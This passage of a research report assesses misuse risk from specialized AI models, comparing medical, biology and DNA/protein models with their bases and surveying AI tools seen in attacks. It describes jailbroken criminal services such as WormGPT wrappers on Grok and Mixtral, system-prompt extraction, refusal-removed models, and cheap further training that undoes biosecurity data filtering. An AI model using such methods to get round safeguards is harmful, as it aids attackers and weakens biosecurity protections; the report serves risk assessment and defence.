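Any such derivative would soon compete with newer models. Ament and colleagues expected the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November and noted early benchmark data suggesting it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. The frontier baseline of 78.0% on ExploitBench dates from August, so a derivative released now should be compared with Claude Opus 5, which led Booz Allen's ranking in October, or with a newer model.

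## Language models tuned for biology and medicine

Many of the public language models tuned for biology are medical models, trained to answer doctors' exam questions or read patients' notes. Very little of that would help anyone cause harm. But researchers have compared medical models with their base models more carefully than they have security models, so the medical comparisons are good evidence of how much extra training adds to a model's knowledge of a field.

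### Medical models and their base models in 2024

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared seven medical language models with the models each was built from. The developers of the medical models had mostly used continued pretraining on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers.

A model's score can depend on details as small as the punctuation around a question, so the team chose each model's prompt individually. They tested all 110 combinations of 11 prompt formats and 10 sets of solved examples, and kept the one that scored best on a separate set of questions.

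The team then used a bootstrap test to check whether each difference could be due to chance. It drew questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, until it had as many as the original test, then recalculated the difference in accuracy between the two models. It did this 10,000 times. The medical model won if the middle 95% of the differences were all above zero, lost if they were all below zero, and tied otherwise. With three solved examples in each prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%.

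*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to ten medical models and added tests based on real clinical notes. On tests of medical knowledge, again with three examples, the results for the original seven models are almost the same as in the earlier study.

| Medical model | Base model | Wins | Ties | Losses |
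|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 30.8% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Meditron-70B | Llama-2-70B | 0% | 69.2% | 30.8% |
| Clinical-Camel-70B | Llama-2-70B | 0% | 63.6% | 36.4% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-8B | 7.7% | 61.5% | 30.8% |
| Meditron-7B | Llama-2-7B | 0% | 23.1% | 76.9% |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 46.2% | 53.8% | 0% |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 7.7% | 92.3% |
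| All seven | | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |

Many of the losses came from badly formatted answers. When the team restricted every model to the answer letters, losses fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, while wins hardly changed, at 11.2%. The medical training had apparently made some models worse at formatting their answers without teaching them much medicine.

Less careful testing can easily make a tuned model look better than it is. When the team chose prompts to suit only the medical model and skipped the statistical test, the medical models' win rate without solved examples rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. For Clinical-Camel-70B, the choice of prompt alone raised the win rate from 0% to 54.5% and removed all its losses. On one test, the best prompts for Clinical-Camel-70B and its base model differed mainly in the symbols around the words "Question" and "Answer". Comparisons of security models could have the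 same weakness.

The medical models did better after the team fine-tuned both models in each pair on practice questions for each test. On medical knowledge, they won 53.8% of the comparisons and lost none, although they gained only 1.6 points on average. On clinical notes, 90.7% of the comparisons were ties. An attacker who trained a public derivative further would be in a similar position, and these results suggest that the derivative would give them only a small head start.

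*Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2024) tested medical models on published cases they had probably not trained on, including 347 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The medical model OpenBioLLM-70B scored 74.1% on these, and the general model Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 74.6%. The smaller OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30.0%, far below Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 64.3%.

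That second comparison is unfair to the medical training because Llama-3-8B-Instruct had Meta's training in following instructions, while Jeong and colleagues list the raw Llama-3-8B as the base of OpenBioLLM-8B. Another medical model, Meditron-7B, scored 4.9%. Random guessing would score higher even with 20 options per question, so Meditron-7B must often have failed to give a usable answer. Med42-70b clearly succeeded, scoring 56.5% compared with 43.5% for the chat version of Llama 2 at the same size.

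### Results for newer medical models

Those models are all old now, and the medical models in more recent studies do better on exam questions. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) compares 13 medical models of under 10 billion parameters with their base models on eight mostly exam-style tests. Twelve of the 13 averaged higher than their base model, and the thirteenth seems to have had faulty weights. BioMed-R1-8B had the highest average of the 13, 61.3%, up from 51.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But the general-purpose Qwen3-8B averaged 66.0% with no medical training.

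The study also includes a new test, MR-Bench, based on 1,000 real hospital admissions. The model reads part of a patient's record and chooses suitable medicines or procedures.

| Model | Medical training | Exam-style tests | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no | 51.5% | 28.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, from Llama 3.1 | yes | 57.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | no | 54.6% | 40.4% |
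| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, from Qwen 2.5 | yes | 58.4% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | no | 44.0% | 37.1% |
| MedGemma-4B, from Gemma 3 | yes | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 66.0% | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 | no | not tested | 64.1% |

Google's MedGemma-4B gained 7.6 points on the exam-style tests but lost 10.2 on the hospital records, so the exam scores alone would have misled readers about its performance on real records.

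HuatuoGPT-o1's builders trained two base models with the same method. The method added 8.8 points to Llama 3.1's score on hospital records but only 0.6 to Qwen 2.5's, which was much higher to begin with. An attacker who applied a published training method to a newer base model might therefore gain much less than the original builders did.

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, make the strongest case for medical training. They tested 61 models on 30 benchmarks. In early trials they noticed that medical models were especially likely to give correct answers in the wrong format, so they wrote a grader that accepts such answers. On their main score, the win rate against the other models, MedGemma-27B got 0.502 on the tests with checkable answers, compared with 0.461 for its base model, Gemma 3 27B.

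Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest on those tests, at 0.663, so MedGemma-27B closed about a fifth of the gap. Qwen3 14B Thinking, a general-purpose model about half the size of MedGemma-27B, scored 0.544.

Warner and colleagues conclude that medically tuned models outperform their general-purpose counterparts, but not all of their results agree. Baichuan-M3, a medical model built on Qwen3 235B, scored slightly below it on tests with checkable answers (0.598 against 0.603) and clearly above it on open-ended tasks (0.568 against 0.516). For another medical model, AntAngelMed, they give two sets of scores, one showing a gain of 0.035 over its base model and the other a gain of 0.002.

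Some of the advantage disappears when a model can look things up. *MedMeta* (2026) tests whether models can draw the right conclusion from a group of medical studies. AI judges rated MedGemma above Gemma when both worked from memory. When both had the source material, neither the AI judges nor human experts rated them significantly differently. An attacker who can give a general-purpose model the right papers may therefore have little need for a specialized one.

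Medical training can even make a model worse at medical vocabulary. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that UltraMedical, made from Llama 3.1 8B, did worse than its general-purpose counterpart on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms. Yet UltraMedical was one of the 12 models that improved on exam-style tests.

Training probably adds most when the base model has seen little text of the relevant kind. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes models trained on a new collection of German medical text. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 won about 3.5 times as often against a much larger general-purpose model, though the specialized models also tended to mix languages and ramble. By the same reasoning, an attacker would gain more from training on obscure material than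 on textbooks and papers that the base model has probably already seen.

### Models trained for research tasks

Several groups have trained open models to help with laboratory research and drug discovery, which are closer to what worries biosecurity experts than answering medical exam questions is.

| Model | Starting point | Training | Tasks | Builders' main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TxGemma | Gemma 2 | fine-tuning on drug-development tasks | predicting the properties of possible medicines | matches or beats the best general and specialist models |
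| ether0 | a 24-billion-parameter model | reinforcement learning, plus training on model-written solutions | designing and modifying organic molecules | answers questions that models without step-by-step reasoning often can't |
| Biomni-R0-32B | Qwen3-32B | fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | ten biomedical benchmarks using tools | 0.669, up from 0.346 |
| C2S-Scale 27B | Gemma 2 | training on cell data and text, then reinforcement learning | predicting how cells respond to drugs | beats single-cell models and general language models |

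Biomni-R0, from Stanford and UC Berkeley, has the clearest numbers. According to *Biomni-R0* (2025), a blog post about the project, its builders first trained it on records of Claude Sonnet 4 at work and then rewarded it for correct, properly formatted answers. The smaller 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.588, ahead of both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. If the best frontier model scored below 0.588, then the 32-billion-parameter version closed at least 133% of the gap:

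$$\frac{0.669 - 0.346}{0.588 - 0.346} \approx 1.33$$

That is a much better result than any of the medical models', but part of it probably comes from using tools properly. On rare disease diagnosis, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.67. A modern 32-billion-parameter model has surely learned more about rare diseases than a score of 0.03 implies, so it was probably failing to use the tools or to give its answer in the required form. If the ten benchmarks count equally, this one accounts for about a fifth of the total gain. The builders also trained Biomni-R0 in the software environment they designed for the Biomni agent, so its lead, like PrivEsc-LLM's, might shrink in another harness.

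An attacker who wanted to copy the method for harmful work would have trouble with the first step, getting the examples. Claude Sonnet 4 could supply examples of ordinary biomedical research, but a closed model may well refuse to supply examples of dangerous work. The attacker would need an open model already good enough to provide them.

More than 10,000 labs use a prototype of the Biomni agent, which gives a language model biomedical tools and databases, according to Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026). The figure is for the agent, not Biomni-R0-32B, which Biomni has published as a research preview.

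TxGemma and ether0 are harder to compare with today's frontier models. *TxGemma* (2025) reports strong results across a wide range of drug-development tasks, including against specialist models. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025), the paper on ether0, warns that the model may do poorly outside the tasks it was trained on, such as in inorganic chemistry. The paper leaves tool use to future work, although ether0's base model had been trained for it.

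Yale and Google developed C2S-Scale, according to van Dijk Lab's *C2S-Scale-Gemma-27B model card*. They used it to search for drugs that might help the immune system recognize cancer cells. *Cell2Sentence-Scale 27B* reports in its abstract that the model predicted one drug, silmitasertib, would have an effect that depended on the immune signals already present, and that experiments on human cells confirmed this. One confirmed prediction shows that the model can be useful, but not how often its predictions are right.

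Frontier models have improved a great deal since Biomni-R0 beat GPT-5 in September 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passes 28.7% of a set of difficult genetics problems, while GPT-5 scored below 5% on the original version of the test. Zhang, in *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50*, reports near-perfect results on 50 data-analysis questions from a benchmark where frontier agents originally scored about 17% to 21%. Some of that increase came from removing or correcting ambiguous questions. Zhang's agents also used add-on scientific instructions, which improve a model's work without training it.

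Open-weight models have stayed fairly close to the best closed models. On Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench leaderboard*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 81.1%, and GPT-6 Astra has 79.3%. The open-weight Kimi K3 has 72.6%, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Biomni-R0 has no score on this test, so how it compares is uncertain, but an attacker choosing a model for biology today would probably start with Kimi K3 or something newer.

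Specialization can still help at the frontier. *LifeSciBench* compares five frontier and specialized models on research tasks, and OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind, does best. As with GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI can start with a stronger model than outside builders can. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) also notes that purpose-built biology tools still beat large foundation models on specific tasks, although its example concerns models of DNA.

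### The missing biosecurity scores

Biosecurity evaluators want to know whether a model could help someone carry out dangerous laboratory work, for instance by working out why an experiment failed. Exams for doctors don't measure this, and neither do tests of how well a model predicts a drug's behavior, though those tests involve some of the same biology.

*Evaluating AI Agents in Biology*, from Biomni's developer Phylo, describes similar limits in biology benchmarks, listing what each one covers and where it falls short. The biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult written test, measure academic knowledge but not practical skills. LAB-Bench includes troubleshooting laboratory protocols, but it tests small, separate skills rather than a whole research project. A model could therefore do well on every part of LAB-Bench that matters to an attacker and still be unable to guide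 a project from start to finish.

Researchers have run tests closer to misuse on general-purpose models. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 frontier models on eight biology benchmarks, running each ten times. The benchmarks included the written part of the Virology Capabilities Test and the biology questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to weapons. On the virology test, the top score rose more than fourfold over the period studied, and OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as human virologists.

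None of the medical studies or builders' accounts described here reports a biosecurity test score for a public derivative. Jeong and colleagues included virology as one of nine subjects from a general benchmark, but those are ordinary exam questions. OpenAI tested a version of gpt-oss that it had itself tuned for biology, not one released by others.

Without such scores, nobody can calculate a public biology model's gain over base on the skills that matter for misuse, let alone its share of the gap closed. Their absence seriously weakens the evidence, but getting them for written tests would take fairly little work. Evaluators could download Biomni-R0 and Qwen3-32B and give both the same virology questions, with prompts chosen separately for each.

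The medical results suggest that the gain would be small and a newer general-purpose model would do better. PubMedQA, a test of reading research abstracts, is one of Justen's eight benchmarks and also appears in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. UltraMedical scored 78.9% on it, only 1.3 points more than Llama 3.1. But Biomni-R0's much larger gain came from reinforcement learning on tasks with known answers, and nobody can rule out a similar gain on laboratory troubleshooting without testing for it.

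### Builders and scoring in biology and security

These biology models come mostly from university researchers and large companies with medical or scientific aims, and none of these developers advertises a harmful use. Phylo lists among its research a letter calling for developers to build biosecurity safeguards into AI tools for biology. By contrast, some uploaders on Hugging Face openly market security models for attacks.

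Legitimate demand partly explains this difference. Penetration testers have a lawful use for a model that is good at attacking systems, so a builder can sell or publish one openly. Biology has no similar profession that would want a model trained to cause harm. Anyone who did train one would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of advertising is only weak evidence that such models don't exist. An attacker could also use one of the thousands of general-purpose models that people have modified to remove refusals.

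Success is also harder to score in biology. Software can immediately check whether a model such as PrivEsc-LLM has gained control of a machine. In biology, software can check answers that are already known, such as the diagnosis in an old case, but a new procedure has to be tested in a laboratory. In *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway*, Perozzi describes tests in living cells that confirmed C2S-Scale's drug prediction.

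Builders can use another AI model to grade open-ended answers instead, but the grades may depend heavily on the grader. In one experiment in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1 scored a set of health answers at 0.247, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the same answers at 0.420. That 17-point difference is larger than the gain from medical training for any of the 13 models in the study's exam-style comparison. Reinforcement learning that uses such grades as the reward might produce a model that scores well with the grader but gives advice that fails in the laboratory.

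## Models of DNA and proteins adapted by other laboratories

Unlike medical and biological language models, which answer in words, sequence models output either a score or additional DNA, RNA or protein sequence. Scientists often adapt sequence models for their own purposes. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 biology-related models released since September 2024, of which 253 (21%) are fine-tuned from an existing model. The most common starting point is ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta, with 58 derivatives.

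### What a sequence model predicts or generates

Biologists write both DNA and proteins as strings of letters. DNA uses four letters and proteins use about 20, one for each chemical building block. ESM-2 learned by filling in hidden letters in known proteins. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, trained Evo to continue a DNA sequence, much as a chatbot's underlying model learns to continue text. Evo's training covered about nine trillion letters of DNA, according to The New York Times (2026).

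Perplexity is a common measure of how well such a model predicts a sequence. If the model gives probability *p* to the correct letter at each of *N* positions, then:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that guessed at random among the four letters of DNA would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect one would have a perplexity of 1. Low perplexity on a group of viruses means the model has learned the regularities in their DNA, but not necessarily that it could write the genome of a working virus.

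Researchers can also use the probabilities to score mutations. If the model gives the mutated protein a much lower probability than the original, the mutation has probably damaged it, because evolution tends to weed out damaged proteins. Researchers then check the scores against laboratory measurements.

A chatbot can explain a paper or suggest why an experiment failed, which might help someone who would otherwise be stuck, but a sequence model gives no such advice. Its user has to know what to ask for and which results are worth making, and needs the equipment and practice to turn a string of letters into physical DNA or protein and test whether it works. Biological design tools therefore offer most to people who already have a laboratory. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, accordingly treats them as a different kind of threat from language models.

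### Bacteria-killing viruses designed with Evo

The best-known adaptation of a sequence model had a medical aim. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and doctors could use them against infections that no longer respond to antibiotics. Bacteria can become resistant to a single phage, but a mixture of genetically different phages is harder to resist. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues set out to produce such phages. They further trained Evo models on a well-studied phage and its relatives, then had the models write complete genomes. They released a preprint in September 2025, and *Science* published the study in August 2026.

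Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that the team built 285 of the designs and that 16 of them (5.6%) produced working viruses. Some of the 16 killed bacteria better than the natural phage used as the template. According to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, a mixture of the new phages also killed bacteria that had become resistant to the template, which a comparable mixture of natural phages could not do. The adapted models therefore produced phages of practical value, at least in laboratory dishes.

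People disagree about how new the viruses are. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) compares the work to training a language model on many copies of one famous poem and then asking it for a poem with the same plot. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford who was not part of the team, told The New York Times that the viruses closely resemble natural ones and rely on the same biology, but that they were not just sickly copies. King and colleagues confirmed by microscopy that one of the viruses uses a packaging protein only distantly related to the template's, so the models did more than make small changes to the template.

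The study is weak evidence of what an outsider could do. Some of the researchers had built Evo, so they knew the model far better than someone who had just downloaded it. Peter Koo, a computational biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Nature in 2025 that Evo could not yet design viruses without the team's guidance and filtering. Evo generated about 700,000 candidates, and the scientists had to choose a few hundred to build.

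The success rate also can't be assumed to apply to other viruses. The team chose viruses with very small genomes because it expected Evo to have trouble with larger ones. Crook says more experiments are needed to learn whether the rate holds for other groups. CAS expects the number of designs a laboratory must build and test to rise much faster than the cost of computing as genomes get longer. If so, laboratory capacity would limit an ambitious project long before computing did.

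Nor is the 5.6% a gain over base, since it covers only the adapted models.

### Profluent's gene editors

The biotechnology company Profluent adapted protein models to design gene editors, which are molecular tools for changing DNA at a chosen place. According to a summary of *Design of highly functional genome editors*, the company's model generated 4 million sequences, and the researchers selected 209 for laboratory testing. The best had improved activity or precision.

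Profluent has released its fine-tuned models along with one of the genome editors, OpenCRISPR-1, according to BiopharmaTrend's *Profluent Publishes AI-Designed Genome Editor in Nature, Releases Largest CRISPR Dataset*. Anyone can therefore download the fine-tuned models as well as the base models. They would still have to choose which of millions of outputs to test, as Profluent did when it tested about one in 19,000.

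### Whether leaving data out survives further training

Evo's developers left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect people, and of similar viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi. The New York Times reports that Evo therefore can't generate viruses that threaten humans. This applies to the model as released, but someone could train it further on the missing genomes. Kovac, in *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried*, quotes a commentary by Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, who praise the precaution but say it is an open question how easily and completely further training could reverse it.

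Three groups of evaluators have tested whether further training can restore abilities that developers tried to limit by excluding data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained Evo 2 further on material excluded from its original training, which improved some of the abilities that the exclusion was meant to limit. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, point out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed if nothing had been excluded. The study could therefore measure how much Evo 2 improved on the released version, but not how much of the gap between that version and an unfiltered one the further training closed.

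Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that Evo 2 quickly regained the excluded ability for viruses closely related to those in the new training data, but much less readily for more distant ones. Its predictions about mutations also improved, but their average correlation with laboratory results was only 0.16 (1 would be perfect agreement).

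Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, supplied the missing comparison by training their own versions of ESM-2 with and without viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins improved 99% as much as the others at predicting mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much for viral ones (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). Further training on viral proteins then closed nearly 100% of the performance gap, measured against the unfiltered model instead of a frontier baseline. Even for the largest model, the computing for this further training cost less than $80.

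This largely answers Inglesby and Hanke's question for protein models of that size. The cost rose with model size, so exclusion could be a more serious obstacle in much larger models such as Evo 2, which has up to 40 billion parameters. The $80 also doesn't cover finding and preparing the data, or the skill of the people who did the training. But Maiwald and colleagues used only one kind of further training and think that cheaper attacks may exist.

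Both Wei and colleagues and Maiwald and colleagues found that models usually learned little about groups of viruses that were too different from their training data. Controlling access to the most sensitive data could therefore help developers even after a model is public. It would help less with data that anyone can already download, which includes most of the relevant protein sequences.

All these tests measure prediction. Maiwald and colleagues say that their scores do not measure the ability to cause harm, and that no benchmark yet connects the two for this kind of model. A restored score shows that the safeguard has failed, but not how dangerous the restored model would be. That model might pose little danger if the unfiltered model was never much use for designing anything harmful.

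### How many biological models have safeguards

Few developers have taken even the precaution that Evo's developers took. Epoch AI looked for any documented safeguard, including limits on who can use a model and filters on its output.

| Models | Share with a documented safeguard |
|---|---|
| All 1,196 | 3.2% |
| Frontier language models | 95% |
| All others | 1.4% |

An older survey of 375 biological tools found safeguards in 3% of them, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The newer total looks similar only because it includes the frontier language models, which make up more than half of the models with safeguards.

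The 1.4% is about 17 models. Epoch AI reports that 35% of these filter their training data, which would be about six, or roughly one in 200 biological models. Evaluators have studied this safeguard more closely than any other, and further training can undo it in at least some of those six.

These figures may be slightly too low. Epoch AI used a language model to extract the information from papers, and people then checked every entry that reported a safeguard. Those checks would catch safeguards the language model reported by mistake, but would miss most of the ones it left out. A model also doesn't need a safeguard if it can't do anything dangerous, and only about 23% of the models in the database have publicly released weights.

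A better measure would be the share of potentially dangerous models that have no protection. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* comes closer to this. It describes an earlier index that rated 57 leading tools by their potential for misuse, placing 13 in "Red" (high concern) and 15 in "Amber" (assess case by case). According to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift*, 61.5% of the tools with high potential for misuse, apparently eight of the 13, are fully open source.

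Developers seldom test their own models for risky capabilities. Only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's database have a reported test of this kind, and 68% of those are frontier language models. A laboratory that adapts any other kind of model will usually have no earlier risk test to compare its version with.

### What a novice could do with one

King's team and Profluent showed that experts can adapt a sequence model and get useful designs from it. The evaluators, also experts, showed that an adapted model can regain its scores on prediction tests. These results provide little evidence about what a person with no laboratory training could do after downloading the same model.

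There is at least some direct evidence for language models. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* reports that the research organization Active Site and the evaluator METR have run a randomized trial of whether a language model helps novices with biological work, but it argues that basic measurements of what specialized biological models can do are still missing.

Novices are probably getting better at the computational work. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, reports that coding agents have matured in ways that lower the barriers to computational biology, so a language model might be able to install and run a sequence model for someone who doesn't know how. But that person would still have to judge the output, obtain the DNA and make it work in living cells. Governments can also intervene at the point where people obtain DNA, whatever happens to the models.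 Xinhua reports that Inglesby and Hanke want the law to require suppliers to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and Teran describes the first serious bipartisan US bill that would mandate this screening.

Researchers could safely measure how much a sequence model helps novices by choosing a harmless goal, such as making an industrial enzyme more stable. They could give every volunteer a chatbot and access to a supervised laboratory, give half of them a sequence model as well, and count how many in each group produced a working enzyme.

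## What attackers have been seen using

Investigators sometimes learn which AI model an attacker used by buying a tool on a criminal forum, analyzing malware or checking a provider's records. The model may be a specialized derivative, an open-weight model as released, an open-weight model with its refusals removed, or a closed commercial model. The known cases are not a random sample, and models that leave few traces will rarely appear among them.

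| Case | Model | Type of model | Evidence for the model | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven criminal AI services, 2023 | OpenAI models (six), a version of Llama 2 (one) | six closed, one open with refusals removed | strong for four, moderate for three | anonymous sellers |
| 198 malicious chatbots on public sites, 2023 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude (196), Pygmalion-13B (two) | 196 closed, two open and uncensored | strong | anonymous users |
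| First WormGPT, 2023 | GPT-J | open, possibly trained further | weak | anonymous seller |
| A later WormGPT, October 2024 | Mixtral | open, with new instructions | moderate | forum user |
| Another WormGPT, February 2025 | Grok | closed, with new instructions | moderate | forum user |
| LAMEHUG malware, July 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | open, as released | strong | Russian group APT28 (moderate confidence) |
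| Lone operator's scanning campaign, 2026 | a DeepSeek model | open, apparently as released | strong | Chinese-speaking individual |
| Attack on Taiwan's government, July 2026 | not named | unknown | none | unknown, possibly linked to China |
| Luciferus, August 2026 | possibly Qwen | probably open with refusals removed | weak | forum user |
| Hacking campaigns, December 2025 to August 2026 | Claude | closed | strong | state-linked groups, criminals and an activist |

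Investigators did not identify a public security derivative, such as WhiteRabbitNeo, in any of these cases. The first WormGPT may have been a private derivative, but the evidence is poor.

### Criminal AI services in 2023

In *Malla*, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) studied the early market for criminal AI tools. They searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums and found 14 services that offered to write malware, phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) or scam websites. They obtained working copies of nine, paying for seven.

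The team identified the underlying model in seven of the nine services. For four, it found the answer in the source code, on the hosting page or in network traffic. For the other three, the team trained a program to recognize six candidate models from their answers. The program was right about 87% of the time in tests, and its results agreed with other clues, such as a model name in one service's traffic. It could choose only among those six, so it would have misidentified any other model.

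Six of the seven services used OpenAI's closed models. The seventh, FreedomGPT, used Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, an open-weight model that answers requests other models refuse. The remaining two copies relied on jailbreak prompts, instructions meant to stop a model from refusing.

Sellers advertised several of the services as uncensored, but three of these, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, ran on older OpenAI models that had not been trained to refuse much, rather than on modified open models. All three stopped working when OpenAI retired those models in January 2024. FreedomGPT was still running in March 2024. A criminal who depends on a closed model can lose access when the company retires it, which is a good reason to prefer an open model even if it is less capable.

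The team also found 198 malicious chatbots that people had set up on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites for sharing chatbots. Of these, 174 used GPT-3.5, and only two used an open-weight model. That model, Pygmalion-13B, was a version of Llama tuned for role-play, with no specialist training in security. However, users can only choose from the models these sites offer, so the count is weak evidence of what criminals ran on their own machines.

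In Lin and colleagues' tests, the 2023 open models Pygmalion-13B and Luna were also worse than the older OpenAI models at writing malicious code and phishing material. The team asked all nine services for programs that would exploit two known vulnerabilities. They got 22 programs that compiled, but none of these worked.

It isn't clear that anyone used these services in a successful attack. The team generated a small sample of the services' output and looked for matches in a large malware database and in collections of real phishing emails and websites. They found none, but a match was unlikely with such a small sample, even if the services had many active customers.

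### Services sold as WormGPT

WormGPT was the best known of the early services. According to Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025), it was based on GPT-J, an open-weight model, and ran only briefly on Hack Forums in the summer of 2023 before one of its creators shut it down.

Lin and colleagues describe WormGPT as a fine-tuned model, which would make it an early specialized derivative built for crime. But they paid for access and never received it, so they could not examine the model. Other buyers reported the same problem. WormGPT's two cryptocurrency addresses received $28,325 in under two months, so criminals were willing to pay for such a model, whether or not WormGPT was fine-tuned.

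Other sellers later reused the name. The security company Cato Networks got access to two services called WormGPT advertised on BreachForums, another criminal forum, and found that both were built on existing models. One appeared to be a "wrapper" on Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with instructions to ignore its safeguards, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. The other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI.

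Cato identified Mixtral by getting the service to reveal its hidden instructions. TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* reports that the instructions mentioned details of Mixtral's design, such as how many of its specialist sub-networks are active at a time. This is fairly good evidence, since a seller would have little reason to plant such details in text customers weren't supposed to see.

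It is less certain whether the sellers had also trained the models. TechNadu's *New WormGPT Variants ‘keanu-WormGPT’ and ‘xzin0vich-WormGPT’ Rely on Grok and Mixtral* reports that Cato's analysis found "fine-tuning on illicit data" as well as new instructions, but the evidence reported for each service concerns its instructions. CyberScoop describes tests in which both services wrote phishing emails and password-stealing malware on request, which an ordinary model could also do if it had stopped refusing.

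### Luciferus

On August 24, 2026, researchers at the security company Sophos found an advertisement for a service called Luciferus on the hacking forum Exploit. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not verify this and thinks, with low confidence, that Luciferus is built on Qwen.

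Sophos also warns that many supposedly proprietary criminal models are probably fine-tuned open models, or existing models with new instructions or extra software around them. Training a new model from scratch takes far more money and expertise than most sellers have. The seller of Luciferus lists subscriptions at $35 to $75 a month in the forum advertisement, but at about $22 to $47 on the service's own website.

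When Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple piece of malware, it replied with an explanation in Russian and some code, which Sophos did not run. The response is evidence that Luciferus will comply with such requests, but not that it is better at hacking than the free model it was probably built from. The summary of Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* uses "uncensored" to mean only that the model complies.

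In the advertisement, the seller also offers to train a private model on the buyer's own data for a negotiated price, which would produce a specialized derivative. The website doesn't mention this offer, and Sophos did not report that anyone had bought it.

### Malware that called an ordinary Qwen model

The clearest case of an attacker using an open-weight model is LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported in July 2025. It arrived in emails to government officials. According to The Hacker News (2025), the malware sent written descriptions of tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a general coding model from Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. MITRE, an organization that catalogues attackers' methods, says LAMEHUG used these commands to gather information about the infected computer and collect documents.

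The evidence for which model the attackers used is unusually strong because investigators had the malware itself. They are less sure who sent it. CERT-UA linked the activity to the Russian hacking group APT28 with a "moderate level of confidence", as quoted in Security Affairs' *LameHug*.

These attackers chose a general-purpose model even though Kindo had already released a security one, a version of WhiteRabbitNeo based on a smaller model from the same Qwen2.5-Coder family. LAMEHUG needed only short, routine commands, which the general-purpose model could write without any security training. The requests also looked harmless enough that refusals were probably not much of an obstacle. One of the infected files was presented as an "uncensored" AI generator, but only as bait for the victim.

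The attackers used the model through Hugging Face's online service instead of running it themselves. Cato's analysis, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, estimates that they had about 270 access tokens for the service. They avoided the cost of hardware, but the malware contained the model's name and Hugging Face had a chance to cut off their access. If the malware had contacted the attackers' own server, investigators might have found the server's address but not the model's name.

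### Agents built from public software

In July 2026 an attacker used AI agents to break into Taiwanese government systems. The Israeli security company Dream recovered the attacker's working files and published its findings on August 12. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that the agents worked in 12 waves over about four days, broke into 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

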